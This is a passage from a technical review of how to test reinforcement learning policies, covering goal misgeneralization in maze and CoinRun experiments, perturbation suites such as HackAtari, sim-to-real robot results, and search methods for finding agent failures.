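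The baseline also affects how large an improvement looks. Armstrong and colleagues work with a company, Aligned AI, and their paper promotes its proprietary method, ACE. The ACE agent practised further on levels with moved coins, without their true rewards but with one human choice between two candidate goals. It then collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. They call this a more than four-fold improvement because ACE scored 16.20 percentage points above the simple baseline, while the standard agent scored 3.63 points above it. ACE scored 12.57 points higher than the standard agent.

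*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses the same pair of environments and gives a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. An agent that hits a monster therefore scores the same as one that runs past the coin until time expires.

### Colour, shape and colour channels

In the CoinRun test, the coin is still in the level, so the agent can succeed or fail at reaching it. Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze test that measures the agent's preference instead. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then placed it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, neither of which was its training goal. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, not counting those in which the only way to the gem led through the line.

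Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce this result and found that the agent could not always see both objects. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The agent may often have gone to the gem because it was the only object it could see.

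They built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, pure colours and objects that stay visible at low resolution. The mazes have no dead ends, so an agent never has to cross one object to reach the other. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train hundreds.

They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, enough for all of them to converge, and took every test on the same 1,000 held-out mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded two numbers per agent in each test:

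- **Capability** is the average episode length. A trained agent reaches an object in about 4 steps, and one that moves at random takes about 96.
- **Preference** is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches a given object first. Agents stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to the line, so 80% counts as a full preference.

Plotting the two against each other separates a capable agent with an unusual preference from one that no longer works. Average length can mislead because an agent that gets stuck in a minority of mazes could average 200 steps while its typical episode takes 4, but they found that this rarely happened.

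The table summarises the tests. The agents trained on black backgrounds are a second group of 100.

| Background | Choice in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Textured | Red line or yellow gem | Most agents stay capable and strongly prefer the gem; several have no preference |
| Textured | Green line or yellow gem | Most agents stay capable; many prefer the line, others the gem |
| Textured | Blue line or yellow gem | Some agents lose capability |
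| Black | Red or green line, each against the yellow gem | The two tests give similar results |
| Black | Red line or green line | A roughly even split, with many agents showing no strong preference |

The first two rows describe the same 100 agents. Nearly all of them seemed to follow colour when the line was red, but many seemed to follow shape when it was green. A tester who had used only the red line would have concluded that the training procedure determines which feature an agent follows.

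#### Why the agents split

The network receives the image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mix of red and green, so on a black background the yellow training line appears in both the red and green channels. A network can earn the full reward by finding the line through either channel or both. Nothing in training favours one method over another, so which method a network learns can depend on its initial weights and the particular mazes in its training run.

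A red line shows up only in the red channel and a green line only in the green channel. An agent that relies on the green channel therefore detects only the green line, and one that relies on the red channel detects only the red line. Two such agents head for different lines even though they behaved alike throughout training.

The colours in the textured backgrounds are not spread evenly over the colour channels, so a background can hide an object in one of them. That probably explains why red and green lines gave such different results on textures. Replacing the textures with plain black removed most of the difference.

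If this explanation is right, an agent that relies on the green channel should choose a yellow gem over a red line, because only the gem contains green. Agents that prefer the green line to the red one should therefore prefer the gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a regression across the 100 agents and found that one preference accounts for 56% of the variance in the other (R² = 0.56).

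Luck in the tests is unlikely to explain the rest, because over 1,000 mazes chance gives an agent's score a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Agent 8894 preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned the line's shape as well as a colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible in only one colour channel, so they expected no split between the agents. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they still divided roughly evenly, and the paper doesn't explain why. The choice of channel therefore explains part of the variation between runs well, but not all of it.

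### Behaviours found in a single agent

To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is in all three colour channels, which gives a network more ways to find the line. Each agent took 11 tests of 1,000 mazes, with two objects in each maze, which produced 22 numbers per agent. They searched these numbers using clustering, outlier detection and simple sorting.

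Agent 439 was the only one of the 512 to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Agent 2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, although it strongly favoured purple lines. Agents 56 and 3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Agent 2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test, so an outlier can also be the policy a developer would most want.

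Among 512 agents tested on 22 measures, some are bound to look odd by chance. Agent 6406 is probably one of them. It seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but all these preferences were between 45% and 50%. Agent 439's preference over 1,000 mazes is far too strong to be explained by chance.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek list ten unusual agents from this group, including agent 6406. Without it, the list has nine of the 512 agents, or about 1 in 57. By the earlier formula, ten runs have about a 16% chance of including at least one agent from this mixed list of nine. The figure is rough because it depends on which tests they ran and what they counted as unusual. With more tests, more of the 512 agents would probably have stood out.

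These are toy mazes with pure colours, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that the agents may have learned nothing general about colour or shape. They suspect that some random seeds also produce outliers among large models, but they have no direct evidence and consider the same experiment infeasible on frontier models.

### Many training histories, one seed each

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much wider set of altered-level tests on similar mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach either one object or two in sequence, with objects that varied in colour and shape. They later added agents trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with new colours or shapes, for 100 episodes per pair.

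Nothing in training determines how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, yet the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

1/(1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. A tester could save work by testing each policy on a sample of pairs and predicting the rest. But about one prediction in ten would be wrong, so the pairs that matter most still need a direct test.

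These agents followed shape more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found in their maze. The mazes, the image size and the colours all differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. They suggest that a preference found in one environment is a poor guide to preferences in another, even when both use the same kind of network.

Brown and Young also found that an agent's first goal continued to influence its choices after training on a second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Policies should therefore count as equally trained only if they went through the same training stages in the same order.

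Brown and Young used a single seed for each training history, so their experiment can't show how much two agents with the same history differ. They argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for this. The similar histories do help to show average patterns, such as the effect of shape, but without repeated runs a tester can't tell whether one agent's odd preference comes from its history or its seed. Repeating even a few of the histories with 20 seeds each would help to settle this, and Brown and Young's 276 pairs would be a far more thorough test than the 11 that Ramanauskas and Şimşek used.

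### Choosing what to alter

The main weakness of altered levels is that someone has to guess which correlation to break. Langosco and colleagues could break the correlation between the coin and the end of the level because they already knew about it. In a more complex environment, a developer may not know which correlations exist.

A test based on a reasonable guess can still miss what makes agents differ. The maze test with the red line and the yellow gem set colour against shape, but much of the variation between agents came from colour channels, which nobody had thought to test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this only when they replaced the red line with a green one.

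Correlations in training levels can also involve the number of objects. In another of their games, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen. Moving objects around would probably not have exposed this habit, because collecting every key wastes time only when there are more keys than the agent needs.

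There are soon too many combinations to test them all. Brown and Young's 24 objects form 276 pairs and 2,024 sets of three, and changing the walls, background or starting point adds more. A developer can narrow the choice by reading the generator's code, listing everything that stays constant or varies together, such as the coin and the end wall, and then making levels that break these patterns one at a time.

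But the generator's code won't reveal every correlation. In the maze with the green and purple signals, the row predicted the right goal only because the policy always took the same row after the same signal. The generator had no such rule, so a developer reading the code would have found nothing to alter. Automated search can find levels that no one thought of, but it still needs some measure of which levels to examine.

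An alteration can also change more than the tester intended. Some agents could no longer navigate properly when the line turned blue, and an agent's apparent preference means little in that case. Shrinking the image hid objects that were clearly visible at full resolution. A tester should therefore check the altered levels as the agent receives them, and confirm that the policies can still navigate competently, before concluding anything about their goals.

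## Testing under fixed sets of changes to the environment

Altering levels one pattern at a time works best when a tester already suspects which pattern a policy relies on. Testers need less prior insight to use a perturbation suite, which is a fixed list of changes such as heavier objects, noisy sensors, delayed actions or different game rules. The tester applies each change to every policy at several strengths and records one return for each combination of policy, change and strength in a table. Because the list stays the same, a developer can run it again after each retraining and compare the new policy with the old ones.

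### What a suite changes

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of more than 60 tasks, most of them involving simulated robots, and groups the changes by where they enter the interaction between agent and environment.

| Part changed | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The policy acts on a false reading | Random noise in the sensor values |
| Actions | The robot carries out a different action from the one the policy picked | Random noise in the motor commands |
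| Environment | The physics or the scene differs from training | Stronger gravity, a longer torso, a second robot arm in the way |

The suite can also disturb the reward, which affects policies that are still learning. A finished policy normally doesn't receive the reward as an input, so tests of finished policies can usually leave this disturbance out.

Gu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of a simulated running robot trained with PPO. Rewards dropped quickly as the noise grew, especially when the robot had been trained without noise. On a four-legged robot, disturbing the observations every 50 steps hurt performance more than disturbing them every 100 steps. These results show how well PPO performs under disturbance in general, but not how much separate PPO runs differ.

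The strengths of different changes have no common unit. Noise of 0.1 may be large for one sensor and negligible for another, and it can't be directly compared with a 10% increase in gravity. A test suite can therefore compare policies under the same change, but it can't show which change a policy handles worst unless the tester bases the strengths on conditions the policy is likely to meet in use.

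### Reading response curves

A response curve plots a policy's return against the strength of one change to the environment. The tester draws one curve per seed on the same graph. The curves start at strength zero, where equally trained policies have nearly the same return.

If the policies' performance curves fall together as the change gets stronger, the training procedure produces the weakness reliably, and retraining with a new seed is unlikely to help. If they separate, the training procedure does not determine how a policy responds to the change, so the response depends on the run. Curves that separate can meet again at low performance once the change is too strong for any policy. The five cheetah policies that Kumar and colleagues trained to differ were furthest apart in performance at a force of 300 and close together again at 900.

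Some of the separation between policies is only evaluation noise. Over 100 attempts, the standard error of a measured success rate is 2.2 percentage points at 95% and 5 points at 50%. The measured rates of even identical policies will therefore spread out as their success falls towards 50%.

When success falls steeply as a change gets stronger, comparing policies at a single strength can also exaggerate a small difference between them. Suppose one policy's success falls steadily from 100% to zero as the load on a robot rises from 4 to 5 kg, and another's does the same between 4.5 and 5.5 kg. At 5 kg, the first always fails and the second succeeds half the time, although their tolerances differ by only half a kilogram. It helps to report the strength at which each policy's success drops below a set level, such as 80%. In this example, those loads are 4.2 kg and 4.7 kg.

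Performance can drop so abruptly that a test using widely spaced values misses where the drop begins. Yin and colleagues found that their policies moved a real robot arm smoothly with a delay of about 40 milliseconds between sensing and acting, but became jerky and performed much worse at 60 milliseconds.

Returns can also drift for reasons unrelated to the change. In their paired runs of the same agent, Fujimoto and colleagues introduce the change halfway through one run and subtract the drift in the other:

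effect = (after − before, with the change) − (after − before, without it)

If the return falls from 100 to 70 in the disturbed run and from 100 to 95 in the undisturbed run, the effect of the change is −30 − (−5) = −25. Calculating this effect separately for each seed keeps differences between the policies visible.

### Inside and beyond the training range

Developers often vary the physics during training so that a policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. Yin and colleagues, for example, varied the mass of the object the robot handles between 0.02 and 0.2 kg. Testing at 0.1 kg checks whether the policy learned something that training covered, while testing at 0.3 kg checks how it generalizes to a mass outside the training range.

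Marking the edge of the training range on each response curve shows whether the policies diverge inside or outside that range. Divergence outside it is unsurprising, because training never rewarded one response over another there. If the policies diverge inside the range, they may need more training or may be unable to tell the conditions apart.

A combination of settings can be rare in training even when each value is within its training range. If training draws five settings independently and uniformly from their ranges, all five fall in their top tenths in only 1 of 100,000 draws. A developer who widens the training range to include a value that caused failures can no longer use that value to test policies outside the range.

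### One default environment among many

Every response curve starts from a default environment, which the evaluator has to choose. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this choice can affect results. They compared ways of controlling traffic lights, scoring each by the average delay per vehicle relative to a simple untuned timer, so a score above 1 is worse than the timer. IPPO, a reinforcement learning method, scored 0.84 at a single intersection in Ingolstadt but 1.7 over 164 types of intersection in Salt Lake City, weighted by how common each type is. A tuned timer and another conventional controller beat all four reinforcement learning methods.

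Jayawardana and colleagues trained a separate model for each intersection, so their result is about methods and doesn't show that any one policy fails when moved to another intersection. But comparisons between policies face the same problem, because two policies that match in the default environment may not match in another that would have been just as reasonable a default.

A policy's overall score across a fixed set of environments is a weighted average, Σ pᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is its score in environment i and pᵢ is that environment's weight. The weights can determine which policy scores higher. Suppose policy A succeeds 90% of the time in light traffic and 50% in heavy traffic, while policy B succeeds 70% of the time in both. If traffic is light 80% of the time, A averages 82% and B averages 70%. If traffic is light only 20% of the time, A averages 58% and B still averages 70%. A tester who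 doesn't know the weights should report the score for each environment separately.

### Altered Atari games

A policy may do badly in a changed environment simply because the task has become harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) try to rule this out by making games easier. Their suite, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so the suite overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs.

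In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so its position indicates the ball's height. Some of the same researchers had previously found that agents rely on this cue. In the altered version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should make the game easier, but an agent that uses the opponent's position to locate the ball can no longer do so.

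Blüml and colleagues tested their assumption about difficulty with about 130 people. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version. People did better in the altered version of 13 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze.

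To compare score changes across games, they subtract what a random player would score in each version:

change = [(new − random new) − (old − random old)] / |old − random old|

A change of −100% means the agent does no better than random play. Even IMPALA, the pixel-based method that held up best, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. The table gives raw scores for IMPALA and PPO in some of the altered games.

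| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: all blocks red | 391 | 413 | 303 | 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Boxing: starting positions swapped | 99 | 57 | 94 | 94 |
| Boxing: player's boxer red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| Pong: opponent stands still | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Fishing Derby: fish on different sides | 41 | −98 | 34 | 27 |

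Most of these changes are either on or off, but in Space Invaders the suite shifts the player's shields by one pixel or three. DQN's score fell from 4,173 with no shift to 1,314 with a one-pixel shift and 475 with a three-pixel shift, while PPO's went from 1,406 to 1,533 and then 1,158. DQN scored about three times as much as PPO with no shift, but less than half as much with the three-pixel shift.

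Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts. This conclusion is well supported in Pong, where researchers had already identified the cue. A collapse in performance after a colour change is harder to interpret, because an unfamiliar image can disrupt a network that was following the right object. The PPO agents also receive the game in greyscale, so a new colour changes only the brightness of their input, which could make an object hard to detect.

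The published scores hide most of the variation between seeds. Blüml and colleagues trained PPO with three seeds but pooled the results, and each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of 30 episodes. Suppose two policies score 100 in all ten of their episodes and the third scores zero in all ten. The ordinary mean is 67, but the interquartile mean is about 83 because it discards most of the zeros. This average suits comparisons of algorithms, but it can hide a failing policy that a stress test is meant to find.

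### Why robustness to one change may not carry over

In the two Breakout rows, PPO plays as well as usual with red blocks but almost stops scoring when the paddle and ball are red. A policy has to locate the ball and paddle to return the ball, but it probably doesn't need to know the exact colour of the blocks. In general, a change harms performance when it disrupts something the policy depends on, and passing one test reveals little about the policy's other dependencies.

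Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on screen instead of raw pixels. Colour changes barely affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance.

Two errors of the same size can have different effects. Suppose a robot's movements are off by a random amount, typically 1 mm per step, and nothing corrects the errors. They partly cancel, so after 100 steps the robot is typically about 10 mm from where it should be. A constant error of 1 mm in one direction would add up to 100 mm. A policy that copes with random noise may therefore fail when a motor consistently pushes too hard. It may also fail in states that only other agents reach.

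Robustness to one change sometimes carries over to others. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, retrained a robot's grasping policy with about 100 extra demonstrations in each of three conditions: blue lighting, a blue table background and a different table height. Performance improved two- to seven-fold in those conditions. It also improved two- to five-fold under lighting and background colours for which they had collected no new data, probably because those colours disrupted the same part of the policy's vision. Developers can't count on this in advance, so each change needs its own test, even though there are too many combinations to test them all.

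### Choosing a seed for a real robot

A developer can also use a suite to choose which policy to deploy. Yin and colleagues similarly used action noise to screen out peg-insertion policies that drop the peg and catch it again. Keeping the seed that succeeds most often under noise is equivalent to comparing the seeds' response curves at a single noise strength.

Adding noise to actions is a sensible way to test a manoeuvre that depends on exact timing, but it may miss other fragile strategies. Yin and colleagues report that turning the peg by pushing it against the back of the hole often failed on the robot because the simulator modelled the contact slightly inaccurately. A policy could tolerate noisy actions and still rely on inaccurate contact physics. Varying the friction or the hole's shape would test for this more directly.

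Yin and colleagues report a correlation between success under noise and real-world performance but give no figure for it. When describing the selection, they also don't state how many seeds they compared or how much noise they added. The selected policy needs the exact positions of the objects, which only the simulator provides, so the robot runs a second network trained to imitate that policy from camera images. This imitation step could change some of a seed's strengths and weaknesses.

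Picking the best of several scores also introduces a bias. Suppose five policies all have a true success rate of 80% and each makes 100 attempts. The highest of the five scores will average nearly 85% through luck alone. A developer should therefore test the selected policy again on new episodes before quoting its success rate.

### Whether simulated tests predict real results

Yin and colleagues give more detail for whole tasks. The table compares the success of their camera-based policies in simulation and on the robot.

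| Task | Simulation | Robot | Robot, first try | Robot attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 55% | 85% | 22% | 41 |
| Screw in a table leg | 44% | 56% | 44% | 55 |
| Insert a drawer | 84% | 15% | 6% | 52 |

The drawer was the easiest task in simulation and the hardest on the robot. Robot attempts counted as failures only if a person had to step in, so the policy could drop an object and try again. This may explain why the peg policy did better on the robot than in simulation, but it makes the poor drawer result more surprising. Yin and colleagues attribute that result to small errors in how the simulator models the arm's movements, which matter most when the robot flips the drawer. Calibration had reduced the typical joint error from about 7 degrees to under 2, which was enough for the peg but not for the drawer.

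A simulator that makes some tasks too easy or too hard could still rank several policies correctly on one task. These figures can't show whether it does, because they cover only one policy per task.

Majumdar and colleagues made a more direct comparison between predicted and real performance, using edited photographs in place of a simulator. Their method predicts how well a robot policy will do under a change, such as blue lighting, in four steps:

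1. Edit 100 ordinary camera images so that they show the change.
2. Feed each image to the policy and measure how far its internal representation is from those of ordinary images.
3. Flag the images whose distance exceeds a threshold, which is set so that the share of ordinary images flagged equals the policy's ordinary failure rate.
4. Predict a success rate equal to the share of edited images not flagged.

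If the method flags 70 of the 100 images, it predicts 30% success.

They tried this on two grasping policies with different network designs that both succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. They ran each policy on the robot at least 20 times under each of 12 changes. The rank correlation between predicted and real success, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. The predictions were off by an average of 0.10 and 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method correctly predicted that a different table height would reduce success far more than a person standing nearby. On the robot, the new height cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

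Noise from about 20 trials seems too small to explain the second policy's prediction error of 0.19, although Majumdar and colleagues describe the error as roughly what such noise would produce. Even at a success rate of 50%, where noise is greatest, 20 trials give an average error of about 0.09. The first policy's error of 0.10 is close to that, but the second's is about twice as large, so much of it probably comes from a real fault in the predictions.

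The method also can't detect changes that don't show up in an image, such as a heavier object that looks the same. Both policies learned by imitation, and they differed in design as well as in their training runs. The results therefore suggest that tests needing few resources can predict which visible changes will harm a policy, but they don't establish that such tests can rank equally trained reinforcement learning policies.

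To find out, a developer could run several seeds through a simulated suite and then on the robot. Reliably telling a 60% success rate from an 80% one takes about 80 attempts per policy, or about 50 minutes of robot time at the pace of the peg experiment. Training the camera-based copies would take longer, since each took Yin and colleagues about two days on a high-end graphics processor. With five seeds, a rank correlation of 0.9 or higher between the simulated and robot results would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so five could provide evidence that the two rankings almost match. Detecting a weaker but still useful relationship would take more seeds.

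## Searching for situations in which policies fail or differ

A fixed suite tests only the changes on its list, at strengths chosen in advance. A search algorithm can look for revealing situations that nobody thought to list. The tester describes each situation as a list of numbers θ, such as the bends in a road, the weight of a load or the starting angles of a robot's joints. The tester also gives the algorithm an objective, a quantity to maximise or minimise, and this choice largely determines what the search finds.

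### Three search objectives

Let J(π,θ) be the average return of policy π in situation θ, and J*(θ) the highest average return any policy could get there. A search can look for:

- the **lowest return** of one policy, by minimising J(π,θ)
- the **highest regret** of one policy, by maximising J*(θ) − J(π,θ)
- the **largest gap** between two policies, by maximising |J(π₁,θ) − J(π₂,θ)|

In this made-up example, each objective picks a different maze.

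| Situation | Best possible return | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Regret of policy 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maze | 100 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long maze with dead ends | 90 | 20 | 15 | 70 | 5 |
| Icy floor | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 | 60 |

A search for the lowest return finds the maze with the goal walled off, where no policy can score. A search for the highest regret finds the long maze, where both policies do far worse than they could. Only a search for the largest gap between the policies finds the icy floor. Searching for each policy's highest regret separately would also miss the icy floor, because policy 2's regret is higher in the long maze (75) than on ice (65).

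In the taxi experiment with six to eight jobs, the gap between policies 1 and 2 was largest at seven jobs, where policy 1 always failed and policy 2 always succeeded. Policy 2, however, had its lowest return and highest regret at eight jobs.

A tester can measure the gap between two policies' returns without knowing the best possible return. A gap of 60 means the weaker policy has a regret of at least 60, because the other policy achieved a return 60 higher. But the gap is zero wherever both policies fail equally badly, so a tester still needs one of the other objectives to find shared faults.

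Two policies can also earn the same return while heading for different objects. The tester can look for such cases by measuring something other than return, such as how often the agent reaches the gem first. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) searches for episodes in which a team of agents divides its rewards unevenly, which the team's total return doesn't show. It found 221% more such episodes on average than the strongest earlier method it was compared with.

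Searching for the largest gap favours lucky results, just as picking the best of several scores does. Suppose two policies each succeed half the time in every situation, and a search compares them in 100 situations, running each policy for 20 episodes per situation. The largest measured gap in success rate will typically exceed 40 percentage points. The comparison that produced the largest gap therefore needs repeating with new episodes.

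Ten policies form 45 pairs. The tester can run all ten in every situation and maximise the difference between the highest and lowest returns, instead of searching for each pair separately.

### Predicting failures from the training log

Random testing can take a very long time to find a well-trained policy's failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 test episodes, while training took fewer than 300,000 episodes.

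They sped up the search with a failure predictor, a network that estimates how likely the policy is to fail from a given starting situation. It learns from the training log, because earlier versions of the policy failed much more often. The search has five steps:

1. For each training episode, record the starting situation, the stage of training, and whether the policy failed.
2. Train a network to predict failure from the situation and the stage of training.
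3. Draw a batch of new situations from the usual distribution and predict the final policy's chance of failure in each.
4. Run the final policy in the situation with the highest predicted chance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new batches until the policy fails.

Suppose the chance of failure equals the difficulty of the situation multiplied by the weakness of the policy. An early version that fails 100 times as often then provides 100 times as many examples of difficult situations. The predictor's estimate of the final policy's weakness may be far off, but this error changes all its predictions by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

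The table shows the average number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median and range over five agents per task.

| Task | Random testing | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Humanoid standing | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the median humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure. The predictor took 70 minutes to train, and the search then took 6 minutes.

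The driving agents' failure rates ranged from one in 200 episodes to one in 2,700. The worst agent would complete 100 random episodes without failing about 60% of the time, so a test that short could easily rate it equal to the best.

The method assumes that the final policy's failures are related to those of its earlier versions. That seems to hold in these two tasks, but a policy can develop new weaknesses late in training, as PPO did on the icy maze when it settled on fixed paths.

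A tester could adapt the method to the third objective by training a separate predictor on each run's log, then running both policies in the situations where the predictions differ most. These tests would reveal any apparent difference that came only from an error in a predictor.

#### From failures to failure rates

A search that concentrates on difficult situations will see far more failures than a policy would have in ordinary use. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting the results. They draw situations from the usual distribution, keep each one with a probability w(θ) that rises with the predicted chance of failure, and run only those they keep. Each failure then counts as 1/w(θ):

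estimated failure rate = W × average of (failure / w(θ))

Here a failure counts as 1, a success counts as 0, and W is the average of w over the usual distribution. Suppose 1% of situations are difficult and have w = 1, and the rest have w = 0.1. Then W is 0.109, and about 9% of the tests use difficult situations. If the policy fails in 10% of difficult situations and in no others, about 0.92% of the tests fail. Multiplying this by W gives the true failure rate, 0.1%.

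For driving, this method needed 750 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. The estimate can still be too low if the predictor assigns a very low probability of failure to situations where the policy does fail, because the tests will then rarely include those situations.

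Uesato and colleagues also used these estimates to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Using the weighted estimates, they selected a version at least three times as robust. A developer could compare policies from different seeds in the same way.

### Simulating the episode first

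The original failure predictor learns only which starting situations led to failure. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the observations and actions logged at every step. It trains a world model, a network that predicts how a situation changes after each action, to predict the agent's actions as well. Given a new situation, DreamTest generates several simulated episodes without running the real simulator or the policy.

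At each step, the world model estimates the chance that the episode ends there and the chance that such an ending would be a failure. DreamTest multiplies the two, adds up the products over the episode, and averages the totals over the simulated episodes. Suppose an episode has a 20% chance of ending at step 10, where the predicted chance of failure is 90%, and otherwise ends at step 50, where it is 10%. Its total is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. A search algorithm then looks for situations with high average totals.

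Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on agents that park a car, keep a humanoid upright, and steer a car from camera images. They ran 50 situations proposed by each method in the real simulator and counted only new failures, meaning those in situations that the training log had not already recorded as failures. The table shows the average over ten runs.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Camera driving |
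|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest, best search algorithm | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best other predictor and search algorithm | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Best of fuzzing and random testing | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

Both kinds of predictor found several times as many failures as random testing or fuzzing, which modifies earlier tests. DreamTest's advantage over the other predictors is less certain on the humanoid, where chance could explain it (p = 0.10). Because no search algorithm was best in all three tasks, a tester who must choose one in advance should expect to find somewhat fewer failures than reported here.

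Failures can be harder to predict in off-distribution situations. In ordinary parking situations, DreamTest scored a failing situation higher than a passing one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 63% for parking slots absent from training, but was still 81% for unfamiliar starting positions. A predictor that learns from the training log may therefore be least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where equally trained policies are most likely to differ.

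#### Finding the same failures again

Search algorithms often start from known failures because similar situations may also cause problems, but they can then use most of their tests on failures that are already known. In the camera driving task, one such algorithm guided by DreamTest found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 were exact repeats of failures in the log. Scoring a fresh pool of situations and testing the highest-ranked ones found 12.2 new failures, compared with 3.8 for the search algorithm.

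Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest was accurate enough to keep the search close to a known failure, while less accurate predictors let it drift away. They count a situation as new if any of its numbers differs from the logged one after rounding to four decimal places, so a tiny change to a known failure can count as new. To check for this, they grouped the failures by how the car left the road. The search that started from known failures covered an average of 1.1 groups per run, compared with 4.8 for the fresh pool.

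The log can also be out of date. When Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 logged parking situations with the final agent, 71 recorded failures became passes and 20 passes became failures.

Rerunning known failures is still a quick first check. Uesato and colleagues replayed the situations in which their humanoids had fallen during training, starting with the most recent. For the median agent, this found a failure after about 10,000 episodes instead of 110,000. However, one of the five agents had learned to handle every recorded situation but failed in others.

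### Starting with the hardest settings

A tester without a training log can often guess what makes a task difficult. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses such guesses in a method called Prior Random Testing. For each setting, the tester names the value that should make the task hardest, such as a high starting speed for a spacecraft that has to land. The method tests near those values first, then spreads its tests evenly over the remaining range.

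The method spreads its tests by repeatedly testing near the value farthest from all earlier tests. Suppose a setting runs from 0 to 1 and the earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test is near 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, while 0.5, the middle of the widest gap, is only 0.2 away. The method therefore favours the ends of the range, which suits tasks where extreme values are hardest. If the hardest value is in the middle, a simple transformation moves the early tests there.

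Lin and colleagues tested agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. The table shows the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repeats.

| Method | Balancing a pole | Landing a spacecraft | Driving up a hill | Humanoid walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |

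The method needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. On the hill task, it compared least well with MDPFuzz, a fuzzing method that follows falling rewards. Lin and colleagues had guessed that the car would struggle most when it started at the bottom of the valley, but the failures were some way to the right of it. Low-reward situations also surrounded those failures, which helped MDPFuzz find them. But MDPFuzz's figure of 96 tests excludes 2,000 preparatory tests, so in total it needed about as many tests as random testing.

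In the pole task, every successful episode earns exactly 500. The reward therefore can't guide a search towards failures until it finds one.

### Fuzzing and random testing

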